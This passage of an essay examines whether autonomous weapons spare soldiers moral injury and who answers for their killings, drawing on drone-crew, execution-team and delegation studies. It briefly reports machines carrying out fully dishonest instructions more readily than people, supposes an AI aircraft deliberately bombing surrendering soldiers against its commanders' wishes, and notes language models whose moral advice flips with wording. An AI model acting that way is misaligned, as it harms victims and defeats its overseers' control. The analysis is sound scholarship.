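Arkin's substitute for guilt also brings back a problem MacIntosh hoped to avoid. MacIntosh worries that a traumatised soldier will find it harder to fulfil her later duties, but so will a robot that is disarmed after its fourth strike. If a gunman then runs towards the field hospital, the robot can't stop him, even though killing him is now required. It may be wise to disarm a machine that keeps making mistakes, but even a working substitute for guilt would have this drawback.

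### What a test would have to show

If Riesen is right that reliability is an empirical matter, someone has to test it. Suppose a human guard wrongly kills someone in one of every 1,000 encounters. The machine would have to get through about 3,000 realistic encounters without a wrongful killing before testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was no higher. If it made even one mistake, they would need to test more encounters. The result would also apply only to encounters like those tested.

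The testers would also have to agree on which killings were wrongful. They could probably agree that shooting a medic was a mistake, but they might disagree about shooting a boy who was carrying ammunition to his brother. Tests can show whether a machine follows a standard, but people have to choose the standard first, so tests alone can't settle whether the machine judges rightly.

Research on language models shows how a simple test of moral judgement could mislead. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported giving 22 moral problems to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where the benefits of acting conflicted with a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a follow-up experiment, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Newer models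 may not have this bias, and none of the models was controlling a weapon. But a tester using only one wording would have missed the problem. A weapon might likewise judge the same scene differently if it used a different sensor.

Like the work on psychopaths, these experiments are limited because they measure answers about what someone should do, whereas a weapon has to act. The Dutch offenders gave fairly normal answers, even though more than a quarter of the psychopathic group were being held for murder. Testers would learn more by putting the machine in realistic simulations, under time pressure and with faulty information, and recording which people it killed in them.

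### Whether killing could harm the machine

MacIntosh assumes that the machine will "not be morally harmed" by its decisions. Riesen says the same of the weapons he defends. He argues that they are not moral patients (beings that can be wronged or harmed) because they have no morally relevant preferences and their lives can't go better or worse for them. Punishing them would also be pointless because they feel nothing.

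That view is reasonable for existing weapons, but less obvious for a machine with enough discernment to decide who should die. Burri asks why a weapon with its own goals and desires wouldn't suffer if something thwarted them. Arandjelović dismisses the question, saying that if she really believed this, she would be much more worried about creating such machines. But he is only questioning her sincerity, and the machines might suffer whether or not she worries about it.

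Semler gives a better answer in her account of desire. A desire can be a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, without any feeling. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel anything in particular. A machine could have desires of this kind, and fail to satisfy them, without suffering. Semler also distinguishes consciousness in general from sentience, the capacity to feel good or bad. A machine might have some kind of visual experience without being sentient.

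To suffer moral injury as a soldier does, a machine would need moral beliefs about its own conduct, a lasting record of what it had done, and the capacity to feel bad about violating those beliefs. Arkin's robot arguably has simple versions of the first two. The third is more difficult, and behaviour is weak evidence for it. A language model trained on human writing may say that it feels guilty because people write such things, whether or not it feels anything.

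Work on the welfare of AI systems hasn't settled whether they can suffer. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models had interests worth protecting, but it said it was highly uncertain about their moral status.

The dispute between Véliz and Semler therefore matters for MacIntosh's position. If Véliz is right that responding to moral reasons requires feeling, a machine with real discernment would be able to feel, and it might suffer from what it did. If Semler is right, it could have discernment without suffering. Otherwise, MacIntosh needs a machine that feels moved by moral reasons before it acts but feels no guilt afterwards.

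The machine's judgment could also coarsen without the machine feeling anything. If shooting early completed more missions, a machine that kept learning in the field might begin to shoot on thinner evidence, endangering the next person it met. Engineers could prevent this by freezing what the machine has learned, but then it couldn't learn from its mistakes either.

If the machine could suffer, it would lose the advantage that MacIntosh claims for it over a human subordinate, because the harm would only move from the soldier to the machine. If there were one chance in 100 that a machine suffered as much as a soldier would, the expected suffering per killing would be a hundredth of the soldier's, which wouldn't defeat his argument on its own. But armies can copy machines and use them far more often than people, and with 100 times as many killings, the total expected suffering would be the same.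 The machine would also be worse off than the soldier in at least one respect, since nobody would have asked whether it wanted to enlist.

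## Whether delegation spares the people who remain

The people around the machine can suffer even if it can't. MacIntosh conceded this about commanders and programmers in his 2015 draft, and he thought commanders were especially prone to moral fatigue. This is hard to reconcile with his later argument that nobody bears the burden when an officer passes a decision to a machine.

MacIntosh also conjectures in the draft that a killing may be easier to bear if the killer has thought it through, and that soldiers trained to shoot by reflex may suffer more because they do all their moral thinking afterwards. This counts against delegation, and it leads him to doubt his earlier suggestion that soldiers and commanders might both escape guilt if the decisions were made far from the battlefield, since the soldiers would only be following orders and the commanders would never see anyone die.

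A commander who launches an autonomous weapon can think about the launch for as long as the battle allows, but not about the particular people it will kill, because she doesn't find out who they are until she sees a video or a report afterward. If MacIntosh's conjecture is right, delegation might only postpone some of her distress. But he was writing about people who pull the trigger themselves, and a commander who never does may have less to think through.

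### Who is still exposed

Suppose an army launches an autonomous drone at a convoy carrying rockets, and the drone also destroys a truck full of refugees. Under Litz's broad definition, at least four people could have a morally injurious experience.

| Person | Part in the attack | Kind of event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Trained the software that mistook the truck for a rocket carrier | Learning about the deaths, perhaps months later |
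| Commander | Ordered the launch | Doing something that led to the deaths |
| Operator | Had eight seconds to abort the attack and didn't | Failing to prevent the deaths |
| Observer | Counted the bodies on a video feed | Witnessing the deaths |

Any of them might also feel betrayed. The operator's superiors may have assured her that the software could recognise civilians.

The attack on the truck was a mistake, but MacIntosh's argument concerns killings that morality requires. If the drone had hit only the rockets and their crews, the designer might have been pleased with her work. The commander and the observer could still have suffered, as the guard at the field hospital did.

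Most of these people would be involved even if soldiers attacked the convoy. Someone would still give the order, and someone would probably watch the video. Delegation therefore increases the total harm only if the added harm to them exceeds the harm the soldier avoids. Suppose, with invented figures, that the soldier who fires has a 10% chance of moral injury and the other four have a 2% chance each. The expected number of injuries per attack is 0.18 with the soldier and 0.08 without, so delegation would help unless the average risk to the other four rose to 4.5% or more. The benefit would also disappear if the convenience of these attacks led the army to carry out at least 2.25 times as many.

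### Operators and their machines

Alexander argues that the burden could well move to the operator. He says most writers expect autonomous weapons either to protect soldiers from moral injury or to numb them to killing. Both predictions assume that operators will feel little connection to what their weapons do.

Alexander begins with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that people and their tools act together as a "collective". When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour would say that the chimp and the stick reach the banana together. Alexander applies this to a Marine and his rifle. Once the Marine fires, he can't control the bullet. The wind may shift or someone may step in front of the target, but he still feels responsible for the person it hits. Alexander thinks an operator could feel the same about an autonomous weapon.

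Latour's theory is more useful for describing an action than for predicting how anyone will feel afterwards. Someone who sets a mousetrap also forms a collective with it, but usually isn't troubled by what it does. And a bullet can't choose a different target, unlike a machine entrusted with lethal decisions. Alexander's comparison with a company commander is more convincing. The commander's Marines make their own decisions once she has sent them out, but if one of them commits a war crime, she may feel partly responsible.

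Alexander also draws on research about soldiers' attachment to robots. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and sometimes held something like a funeral when one was destroyed. Some asked the repair shop to fix a damaged robot without replacing its parts, so they would get the same one back. In rare cases, soldiers risked their lives to protect a robot.

But those robots protected their handlers from bombs, and soldiers may not become as fond of a machine that kills people. Many autonomous weapons, including the Harpy, also blow themselves up when they attack, so soldiers would have little time to grow attached to them. Alexander cites another study, by Victoria Groom and her colleagues, that complicates his argument. They wrote that a robot can feel like part of the person who controls it remotely, whereas people respond to an autonomous robot much as they would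 to another person. If that is true of weapons, making a drone autonomous would weaken its operator's bond with it, and the operator would feel less as if they were doing the killing and more as if they were supervising a killer.

Alexander's best argument relies on moral luck, the idea that we judge people partly for things they couldn't control. In an example from Williams, a truck driver runs over a child who has darted into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but he feels terrible, and we would think it strange if he didn't. Alexander expects the owner of a self-driving car to feel something similar if the car kills a pedestrian while she is riding in it. This seems likely, and it doesn't depend on any theory about people merging with machines. An operator might feel worse than the car's owner, since she launched the weapon to kill someone.

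Alexander quotes the philosopher Jai Galliott, who suggests that a weapon may morally injure its operators if it prevents them from making sure that a killing fits their values.

None of this is direct evidence. Alexander calls his article a theoretical exploration and says the only existing data on new military technology and moral distress come from drone crews. He predicts that some operators of autonomous weapons will suffer moral injury, but he can't say how many.

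### Drone crews and analysts

Drone crews are a useful comparison because many people expected distance to protect them. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had 25.0 mental health diagnoses or counselling episodes per 1,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 for the other pilots. After adjustment for age, deployments, length of service and earlier problems, the drone pilots' rate was only about 10% higher, which could easily be due to chance. Distance from the enemy had not made them noticeably healthier. Both rates could be too low, however, because pilots may avoid doctors if they think a diagnosis could end their careers.

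For *Distance in War*, Campo (2015) interviewed more than 100 drone crew members who had killed someone. Nearly three-quarters described an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third described a negative one. Many felt glad to have protected soldiers on the ground and sorry to have taken a life. Campo also reports that 94% had some psychological response, but this includes social and cognitive responses as well as emotional ones, so it is not a rate of illness. An Air Force survey he cites found moderate to extreme PTSD symptoms in 4.3% of drone operators. Campo had no comparison group, and he acknowledges that distance may have weakened the crews' reactions. His interviews contradict the claim by some critics of drones that distance makes killing feel like a video game.

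The best recent evidence on what troubles these crews comes from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed about 370 drone personnel on how often their work had exposed them to 16 kinds of combat event, and compared their answers with their scores on the Moral Injury Events Scale. Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest links with moral injury. Exposure to combat events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders.

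This has mixed implications for MacIntosh. An analyst can watch a child die whether a person or a machine chose the target. But if feeling responsible is part of what injures people, a machine that made them feel less responsible might protect them. As Litz pointed out, the scale is also a poor test of injury. Someone who has watched civilians die tends to score highly whether or not she has suffered lasting damage. The researchers also note that the people with the worst experiences may already have left the job.

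Some of the worst experiences involve no killing by the crew. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes a sensor operator who had been back at work for less than a day when he watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel*, which analyses a 2018 survey of 2,941 people, suggests that this kind of helplessness is linked to moral injury. Among stressful experiences on deployment, the strongest predictors of moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond in a threatening situation.

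An operator who can't stop her weapon could be equally helpless. Twenty-two of the people Campo interviewed said they had held back from a strike because something felt wrong, and all believed they had probably prevented unintended deaths. An operator with the same doubts about an autonomous weapon could only watch if she had no way to abort. An abort button would let her act on those doubts, but she might then blame herself if she didn't press it in time.

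Autonomy might still spare people much of the watching. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on drone operators and PTSD, explains that crews may observe a target's daily routine and family life before they kill him, then study the aftermath in high definition. The review suggests this can create a bond with the target and make the guilt worse. Launching a Harpy at a radar doesn't require that kind of surveillance. But an army that wants to know whom its weapon has killed still needs a person or software to check.

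Analysts may be the closest existing equivalent to the people who would supervise autonomous weapons, because they study the images and help to choose targets without firing anything. Researchers have often left them out of their studies. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) describes a provision that would make the Pentagon measure moral injury, depression and burnout in drone operators and analysts and compare them with aircrews and with soldiers in ground combat. The results would be due a year after the bill became law. If analysts had as much moral injury as the crews who fire, that would weaken MacIntosh's argument, because it would suggest that pulling the trigger adds little to the harm.

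### Execution teams and the hidden button

Prisons have long tried to let people carry out executions without knowing whether they caused the death. In Japan, three officers press buttons at the same moment to open the gallows trapdoor, according to The Japan Times (2018). Kyodo News' *Japan's execution chamber* (2010) explains that only one button works, and that the authorities keep secret which one to reduce the officers' psychological burden. In a Utah execution by firing squad, one of the five rifles held a blank, according to Live Science's *Death Penalty By Firing Squad*. A Missouri manual reproduced in *Death by Lethal Injection* describes a machine with two operators and an electronic circuit that randomly picks which of them controls it.

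These methods only hide from a few people which of them caused the death. *The Pressure of Death Row* describes other Japanese officers putting the noose around the prisoner's neck and washing his body afterwards. Toshio Sakamoto, a former prison officer, told AFP in an interview carried by Malay Mail in 2018 that guards remember the prisoners' breathing and body warmth, and that they get no counselling. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, which analyses three earlier works on execution teams, concludes that the procedures only partly insulate officers from stress. But that analysis couldn't compare officers who knew they had caused a death with officers who didn't, so it can't establish whether the hidden button helps.

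Some evidence suggests that the final act is the worst part. A South Carolina newspaper interviewed ten people who had taken part in executions, and those who had given the injection or pressed the button for the electric chair were the most affected. One of them, a churchgoer named Baxley, became convinced he was going to hell and began to think about suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Executioner was convinced he would be condemned to hell*. A machine might have spared him, but NPR's *Carrying out executions took a secret toll on workers* (2022) was based on interviews with a wider range of people, including lawyers, prison spokespeople and an engineer. Most reported serious mental or physical effects, and only one had received psychological help from the government, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Both sets of interviews may over-represent people who were suffering,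 since they had more reason to talk to a journalist.

The most systematic study is *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005). Moral disengagement means switching off the self-criticism that normally stops people from violating their own standards. People can do this by telling themselves, for example, that the act serves a higher purpose, that someone else is responsible, or that the victim is less than human. The researchers interviewed nearly 250 prison staff in three southern states, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. They also asked the staff how far they agreed with 19 statements, including that murderers have forfeited the right to live (La Nación lists several).

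Members of the execution teams were the most likely to justify executions, deny personal responsibility and dehumanise the prisoners. Staff who comforted the families and the prisoner rejected these attitudes, and guards with no role in executions rejected them less firmly. The study can't show that taking part in executions caused the difference, because prisons may choose people who already think this way, or such people may volunteer. In his encyclopedia article *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura adds that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions. This suggests the work changes people, although he attributes the change to hearing the victims' families describe the murders.

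Dividing the work seems to help people deny responsibility. Bandura mentions a guard at San Quentin who had strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 executions and insisted that he wasn't the executioner. But people can deny responsibility and still suffer. *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* (Psychiatric News, 2001) reports on Osofsky's earlier interviews with 50 staff at Angola prison in Louisiana, where each member of a six-person team handled one part of the prisoner's body. They told him that this spread the responsibility, yet many of the staff he interviewed seemed to feel guilty and worried about their own salvation.

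MacIntosh also cannot easily rely on moral disengagement as protection, because he counts moral callousing as an injury. One executioner told the researchers that his first execution had affected him but the next few hadn't, and added, "It affected me that it didn't affect me." A questionnaire about distress might have recorded his calm as an improvement. If commanders of autonomous weapons stayed calm in the same way, delegation would replace one of the harms MacIntosh describes with another.

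### What people do when they can delegate

Laboratory experiments can show what delegation causes, because researchers control who can delegate. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and the second player and 1 each to the other two. She could also let the second player choose. The other two could then pay to punish the first or second player. When the second player made the unfair choice, they mostly punished him, although the first player had let him choose and profited from the result. The first player was more likely to delegate when punishment was possible.

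This shows that delegating can reduce how much others blame a person, even when everyone can see what she has done. The experiment didn't measure whether she felt guilty. The experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl on delegating to machines comes closer to measuring guilt, but it can't show whether any relief from it lasts.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and his colleagues studied how delegation affects the person giving the instructions. Participants earned more if they reported higher numbers on a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 12% to 16% when they delegated the reporting to a machine and only had to tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy. People seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to spell out the cheating. The researchers measured dishonesty, so relief from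 guilt is only one possible explanation, and lying for a small bonus is very different from ordering a killing.

Köbis and his colleagues also found that machines were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A lieutenant who refuses to shell a village saves the villagers and spares his commander from having to live with their deaths. She loses that protection if she gives the order to a machine that complies.

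### People who use AI to choose targets

Adriana Salatino, Arthur Prével and colleagues studied a situation closer to war in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when there was a risk of harming others. In some rounds, an aggressive or a cautious AI system advised them. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible when they worked with either system. But an indirect measure of agency, the sense of causing what happens, rose in the difficult cases. What people say about their responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to how involved they feel. Because nobody died in the simulation, the study could not show how the cadets would live with a real death afterwards.

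In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. One officer, who had lost people in the attack of 7 October 2023, said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The Israeli army disputed the report and described the program as a database that helps analysts. The officer's remark is what MacIntosh would predict, but it is one person's account of how the work felt at the time. Litz thought the moral conflict might begin only after a soldier had gone home.

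An operator could escape blame, feel that the machine was in charge, and still be unable to sleep five years later. Feeling less in control might even make her worse off, if helplessness is as harmful as the Canadian survey suggests. No published study appears to have measured later moral injury in people who launched autonomous weapons.

A study of whether delegation reduces moral injury would have to be large. If about 6% of soldiers who kill in person develop moral injury, and delegation halves that rate, researchers would need roughly 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to follow participants for years and include designers and analysts as well as operators. The study in the American defence bill can't answer this question, because the crews it covers still fire their own weapons.

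## Who answers for the deaths

Even if delegation protected soldiers' consciences, the families of the people killed could ask who was responsible for choosing to kill them. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that the answer may be nobody, and that armies must therefore not use weapons that make such choices. Much of the later debate about responsibility gaps in war responds to him.

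### The machine that bombs a surrender

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine hasn't misread the scene or its orders. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. His argument runs as follows:

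1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers aren't responsible for what an autonomous machine chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it isn't responsible either.
4. Nor is the machine.
5. So the army may not use it.

He supports the first step by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why, and courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify anyone to charge. He allows that accidents happen in any war, so an occasional death with nobody responsible doesn't rule out a weapon. He objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths, and includes anti-personnel mines among them because nobody decides whom they kill.

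This condition applies to lawful killings as well as crimes. Someone would also have to answer for the killings that MacIntosh thinks morality requires, by explaining why the person had to die, even if nobody deserved blame.

If the programmers warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The case for blaming the commander seems stronger, since we already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target, but she sent this weapon because it could choose its own targets. The more it really chooses, the less her orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to blame her.

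Sparrow didn't think this was true of the weapons of 2007, which he compared to long-range artillery. He worried about machines with something like beliefs and aims, which MacIntosh's machine would presumably have. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to drop the requirement. A machine that waits for approval is slower, and an enemy can jam its link to the person. Even a pilot who approves each shot may be relying on software that has marked an aircraft as hostile.

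### Harmless and impossible to punish

Sparrow thinks holding someone responsible means treating them as fit for blame and punishment, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could lock the machine up, damage it or scrap it, but if it felt nothing, this would only look like punishment. His test is whether we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, and considers holding the robots themselves responsible.

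MacIntosh wants a machine that can't suffer from the decision to kill, but nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. A court could punish one that could, but that machine would then bear the burden in the soldier's place. Sparrow adds that we would have to care about the deaths of such machines as we do about soldiers' deaths, which defeats the purpose of sending them. So no machine can both replace the soldier without suffering and be punished for the deaths it causes.

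Whether the machine can answer for the deaths depends on the link between responsibility and suffering. Someone who agrees with Semler that a machine without feelings could be a moral agent might call it blameworthy. But the families of the dead would gain little from condemning something that couldn't mind. Scrapping the machine and correcting its copies would mainly help soldiers who try to surrender in the future.

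### What the families could still get

People can want several things when they ask who is responsible. Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes five gaps in responsibility. After a machine does harm, there may be nobody to give a public account of it, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Before the harm, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility for machines.

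Compensation is the easiest remedy for the bombing of the column, because the state that launched the aircraft can pay the victims' families without finding anyone at fault.

Giving an account of the deaths is harder. The machine's records might show that it recognised the surrender and calculated that the army needed its guards elsewhere. Filler calls this traceability and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires a human who must answer for what happened. The commander could explain why she launched the aircraft and report what it had calculated, but she couldn't defend the calculation as her own because she would have rejected it. The families would learn the reason for the deaths, but they wouldn't meet anyone who had thought it was a good reason.

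Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, also suggest that a person might agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of holding a particular office. She would need no other connection to its actions. Sparrow's condition seems to allow this, because he asks that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". The families of those killed would have a named person to confront, who could lose her rank or even go to prison.

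But agreeing to bear the consequences of a wrong doesn't make someone guilty of it. A father who promises to pay his son's speeding fines isn't guilty of speeding. If the officer went to prison for the bombing, she would be punished as a guarantor. That might be fair if she had freely accepted the terms, but soldiers aren't always free to turn down a post.

Blame is therefore the only kind of responsibility that can't be assigned, and only when nobody was careless or malicious beforehand. Several of Sparrow's critics argue that somebody usually was careless or malicious.

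### What a commander has to know

In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman argues that existing rules are enough. He sees the weapon as a sophisticated tool and thinks responsibility lies with the people who decide which tasks to trust it with. He relies mainly on command responsibility, the principle that a military superior can be to blame for her subordinates' crimes if she should have prevented them.

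The legal standard takes its name from Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines during the Second World War. It covers crimes a commander *should* have known about as well as those he did know about. Under the more specific 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a superior is responsible if she knew, or had information that should have enabled her to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and she didn't take all feasible measures within her power to prevent or repress it. Schieman notes that countries apply this differently, and that when he wrote, American military law had no specific provision for prosecuting commanders on this basis.

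Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and others planned and carried out the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl, and Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks Green's superiors were also to blame for leaving him in a job he was obviously unfit to do, though this doesn't make Green any less guilty. A commander who used a machine that couldn't tell enemies from civilians would be similarly to blame.

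Suppose trials had shown that the aircraft often missed white flags in fog, and the commander launched it on a foggy morning anyway. She had the information and ignored it. If nobody had tested it in fog, she should have asked why. Rao argues similarly in *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection* that developers can be responsible if a weapon failed in a known way that they hadn't ruled out with enough confidence, even if they didn't foresee exactly how it would fail.

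But suppose the aircraft had accepted 5,000 surrenders in trials and then bombed the next column for a reason that had never come up before. The commander had no information that should have warned her, so she wouldn't be responsible under the protocol. Rao accepts that a few such cases would remain and compares them to a gun misfiring. The comparison is reasonable for the weapons in Rao's essay, which have no mental states and fairly specific tasks, but it is less convincing for a machine that understood the surrender and decided to ignore it.

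Filler is stricter. He thinks it is unethical to use a system in a setting where people can't reliably understand it, and that commanders who authorise its use are culpable. On this view, the commander is at fault for the bombing either because she should have predicted it or because she should not have used such an unpredictable machine. This closes much of the responsibility gap, but it would probably also rule out MacIntosh's machine, which is supposed to make moral decisions that nobody has worked out in advance.

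Command responsibility also fits machines awkwardly, because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a tool can't commit one. Schieman acknowledges that sophisticated weapons blur the line between a soldier and her equipment. If a machine had killed the family in Iraq, Green's superiors might have been just as negligent, but they wouldn't have been murderers, and nobody would have borne the guilt that was Green's. Schieman calls that guilt "the soldier's share" and thinks that commanders' direct responsibility for violence covers it. He answers "so much the worse for fairness" to the objection that this is unfair to commanders.

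Militaries do accept some unfairness of this kind. Filler points out that a captain can lose her command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. But losing a command is a much milder penalty than prison for murder, so the unfairness is easier to accept.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich suggests another basis for holding commanders responsible. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander can be responsible for launching the machine because she controls the risk of harm, even though she may have no control over whether it does a particular harm. But if the risk was small and worth taking, she has done nothing wrong, and there may again be nobody to blame when the machine bombs the column.

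### When everyone has done their job

Simpson and Müller accept that some wrongful deaths would be nobody's fault, but deny that this makes the weapons impermissible.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller reject the comparison, replying that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants clearly answer for the children they abducted and armed. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is likewise responsible for a crash. But Kony intended unjust killing, and an unsupervised learner is obviously dangerous. A learner who passes her test also becomes responsible for her own driving, whereas a machine cannot take over responsibility from anyone, even if it passes every test.

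Their account of ordinary engineering is more persuasive. A bridge has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that its builders owe the public. It must withstand certain loads, temperatures and floods. If it falls in conditions it should have withstood, the engineer is to blame, perhaps along with the official who inspected it. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if the bridge collapses in rain expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to make it that strong.

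Governments would set how reliable the weapons must be, engineers would have to achieve that reliability, and commanders would have to respect the limits on use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their jobs, nobody would be to blame for the deaths that still occurred. The people behind a system may still owe compensation. Simpson and Müller say this of drug companies whose products are worth selling despite rare side effects.

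They consider a standard that tolerates attacks on one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. At that rate, a fleet of machines that attacked 2,000 combatants could attack 20 non-combatants without anyone being at fault. If it attacked 30, somebody would probably be at fault, but no family could tell whether its relative was one of the extra ten.

Simpson and Müller would allow deaths for which no one is responsible only if the machines put enemy non-combatants at less risk than a human army would, and at the lowest risk the technology permits. A civilian might reasonably prefer a smaller chance of dying, even if no one would be responsible, to a larger chance with someone to blame. But this argument works best for machines that pursue fixed aims and sometimes make mistakes, and Simpson and Müller place the responsibility gap at a lower level of autonomy than Sparrow does. The argument fits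 less well when an aircraft recognises that soldiers are surrendering and bombs them anyway, which is quite different from a bridge collapsing in a flood.

In his post on the Blog of the APA, Riesen expects responsibility for autonomous weapons' mistakes to fall on different people in different cases, including operators and defence contractors. He considers this an improvement because young adults now carry much of the moral burden of war. Simpson and Müller would add senior officers, politicians and regulators. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility within the military chain of command.

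This would move responsibility towards people with more power over the weapons, which seems fair. It is also quite different from what MacIntosh promises. Even if Riesen's arithmetic about sharing blame is right, he relieves the soldier by giving other people a share, so he can't also say that nobody bears the burden.

### Whether anything is missing

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can trace the harm to a person, that person can answer for it. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, then we are wrong to demand a culprit. When lightning kills a walker, nobody is responsible, and we don't think somebody ought to be.

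Oimann and Tollon trace this disagreement to a 1962 paper by Peter Strawson. Before him, philosophers generally thought that facts about a person, such as whether she was free to act otherwise, settled whether she was responsible, and therefore whether others could rightly hold her responsible. Strawson thought instead that our practices of resenting and forgiving one another determine who is responsible. Sparrow looks for someone with enough control over the bombing and finds nobody. Tigard, who follows Strawson, thinks our practices are varied and flexible enough to adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon found no author who shared Strawson's view and also believed in a responsibility gap.

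Tigard may be right that the families would be mistaken to demand a culprit after the bombing. But unlike a lightning strike, the bombing followed from the army's choice to replace a pilot, who could have been blamed, with a machine that can't be. The families can object to that choice even if they accept that nobody is to blame for the bombing itself.

### Whether the person who delegates is off the hook

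The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people can't transfer responsibility for decisions to use force. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* states that humans bear this responsibility both legally and ethically. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci defends a strong version of this idea. As Danaher presents it, people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the result, although the delegate may come to share it. For example, hospital managers who divide a budget among treatments are responsible for the result, and Di Nucci sees no reason why letting a machine divide it should change that.

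Danaher replies that delegating a choice is somewhat different from making it. The farmers who disagreed about their field may be right to go to an arbitrator even if her ruling is bad. He adds that nobody should have to bear responsibility for a tragic choice, so nothing is lost when a machine makes it. The second reply doesn't help MacIntosh, who thinks the killing is clearly required. The first is weaker for machines than for arbitrators, since people can disown an arbitrator's ruling partly because she is there to defend it.

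Di Nucci's claim seems right when the delegate does what the delegator wanted, but too strong when the delegate does something she would have forbidden. A commander who sends a pilot to destroy a convoy is responsible for its destruction. If the pilot attacks a school instead, she is much less responsible for that, unless she had reason to expect it.

In MacIntosh's main case, the machine kills the people the officer intended it to kill, so Sparrow's responsibility gap hardly arises. The officer may feel better than if she had shot them herself, but she is no less responsible for their deaths than if she had sent a soldier.

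Some people would delegate to avoid this responsibility. Alan Rubel and two co-authors use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility for an outcome by routing the decision through another agent or a machine. In one of their examples, which Danaher discusses, Facebook's automated system for recommending advertising categories had enabled antisemitic advertisements. The company promised changes but denied responsibility for what had happened, citing the system's complexity. Rubel and his co-authors found this too convenient, since Facebook controlled how it used the system and profited from it.

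A general could do the same by setting the aircraft's standard for recognising a surrender so high that hardly anyone could meet it, and later saying the machine had decided. Filler uses "moral car wash" to describe how layers of computation can let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act.

Danaher answers that laundering isn't a problem when the choice is truly tragic, because there was no responsibility worth keeping. He concedes that people will falsely claim their choices were tragic. The open discussion he wants before any delegation would be a real safeguard, since it would leave a record of who approved the machine and why. The general's superiors could then ask him about the surrender setting. But the safeguard works by making people answer for having delegated, so they would keep some of the burden that delegation was supposed to remove.

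Blame can also fall on someone with very little power over the machine. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Danaher cites her argument that people may unfairly blame harm on users who had no say in the design of an automated driving system, and overlook the companies that own and control it. The military equivalent might be the operator who had eight seconds to stop the drone from hitting a truck full of refugees. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they lacked knowledge or control, leaving their subordinates accountable.

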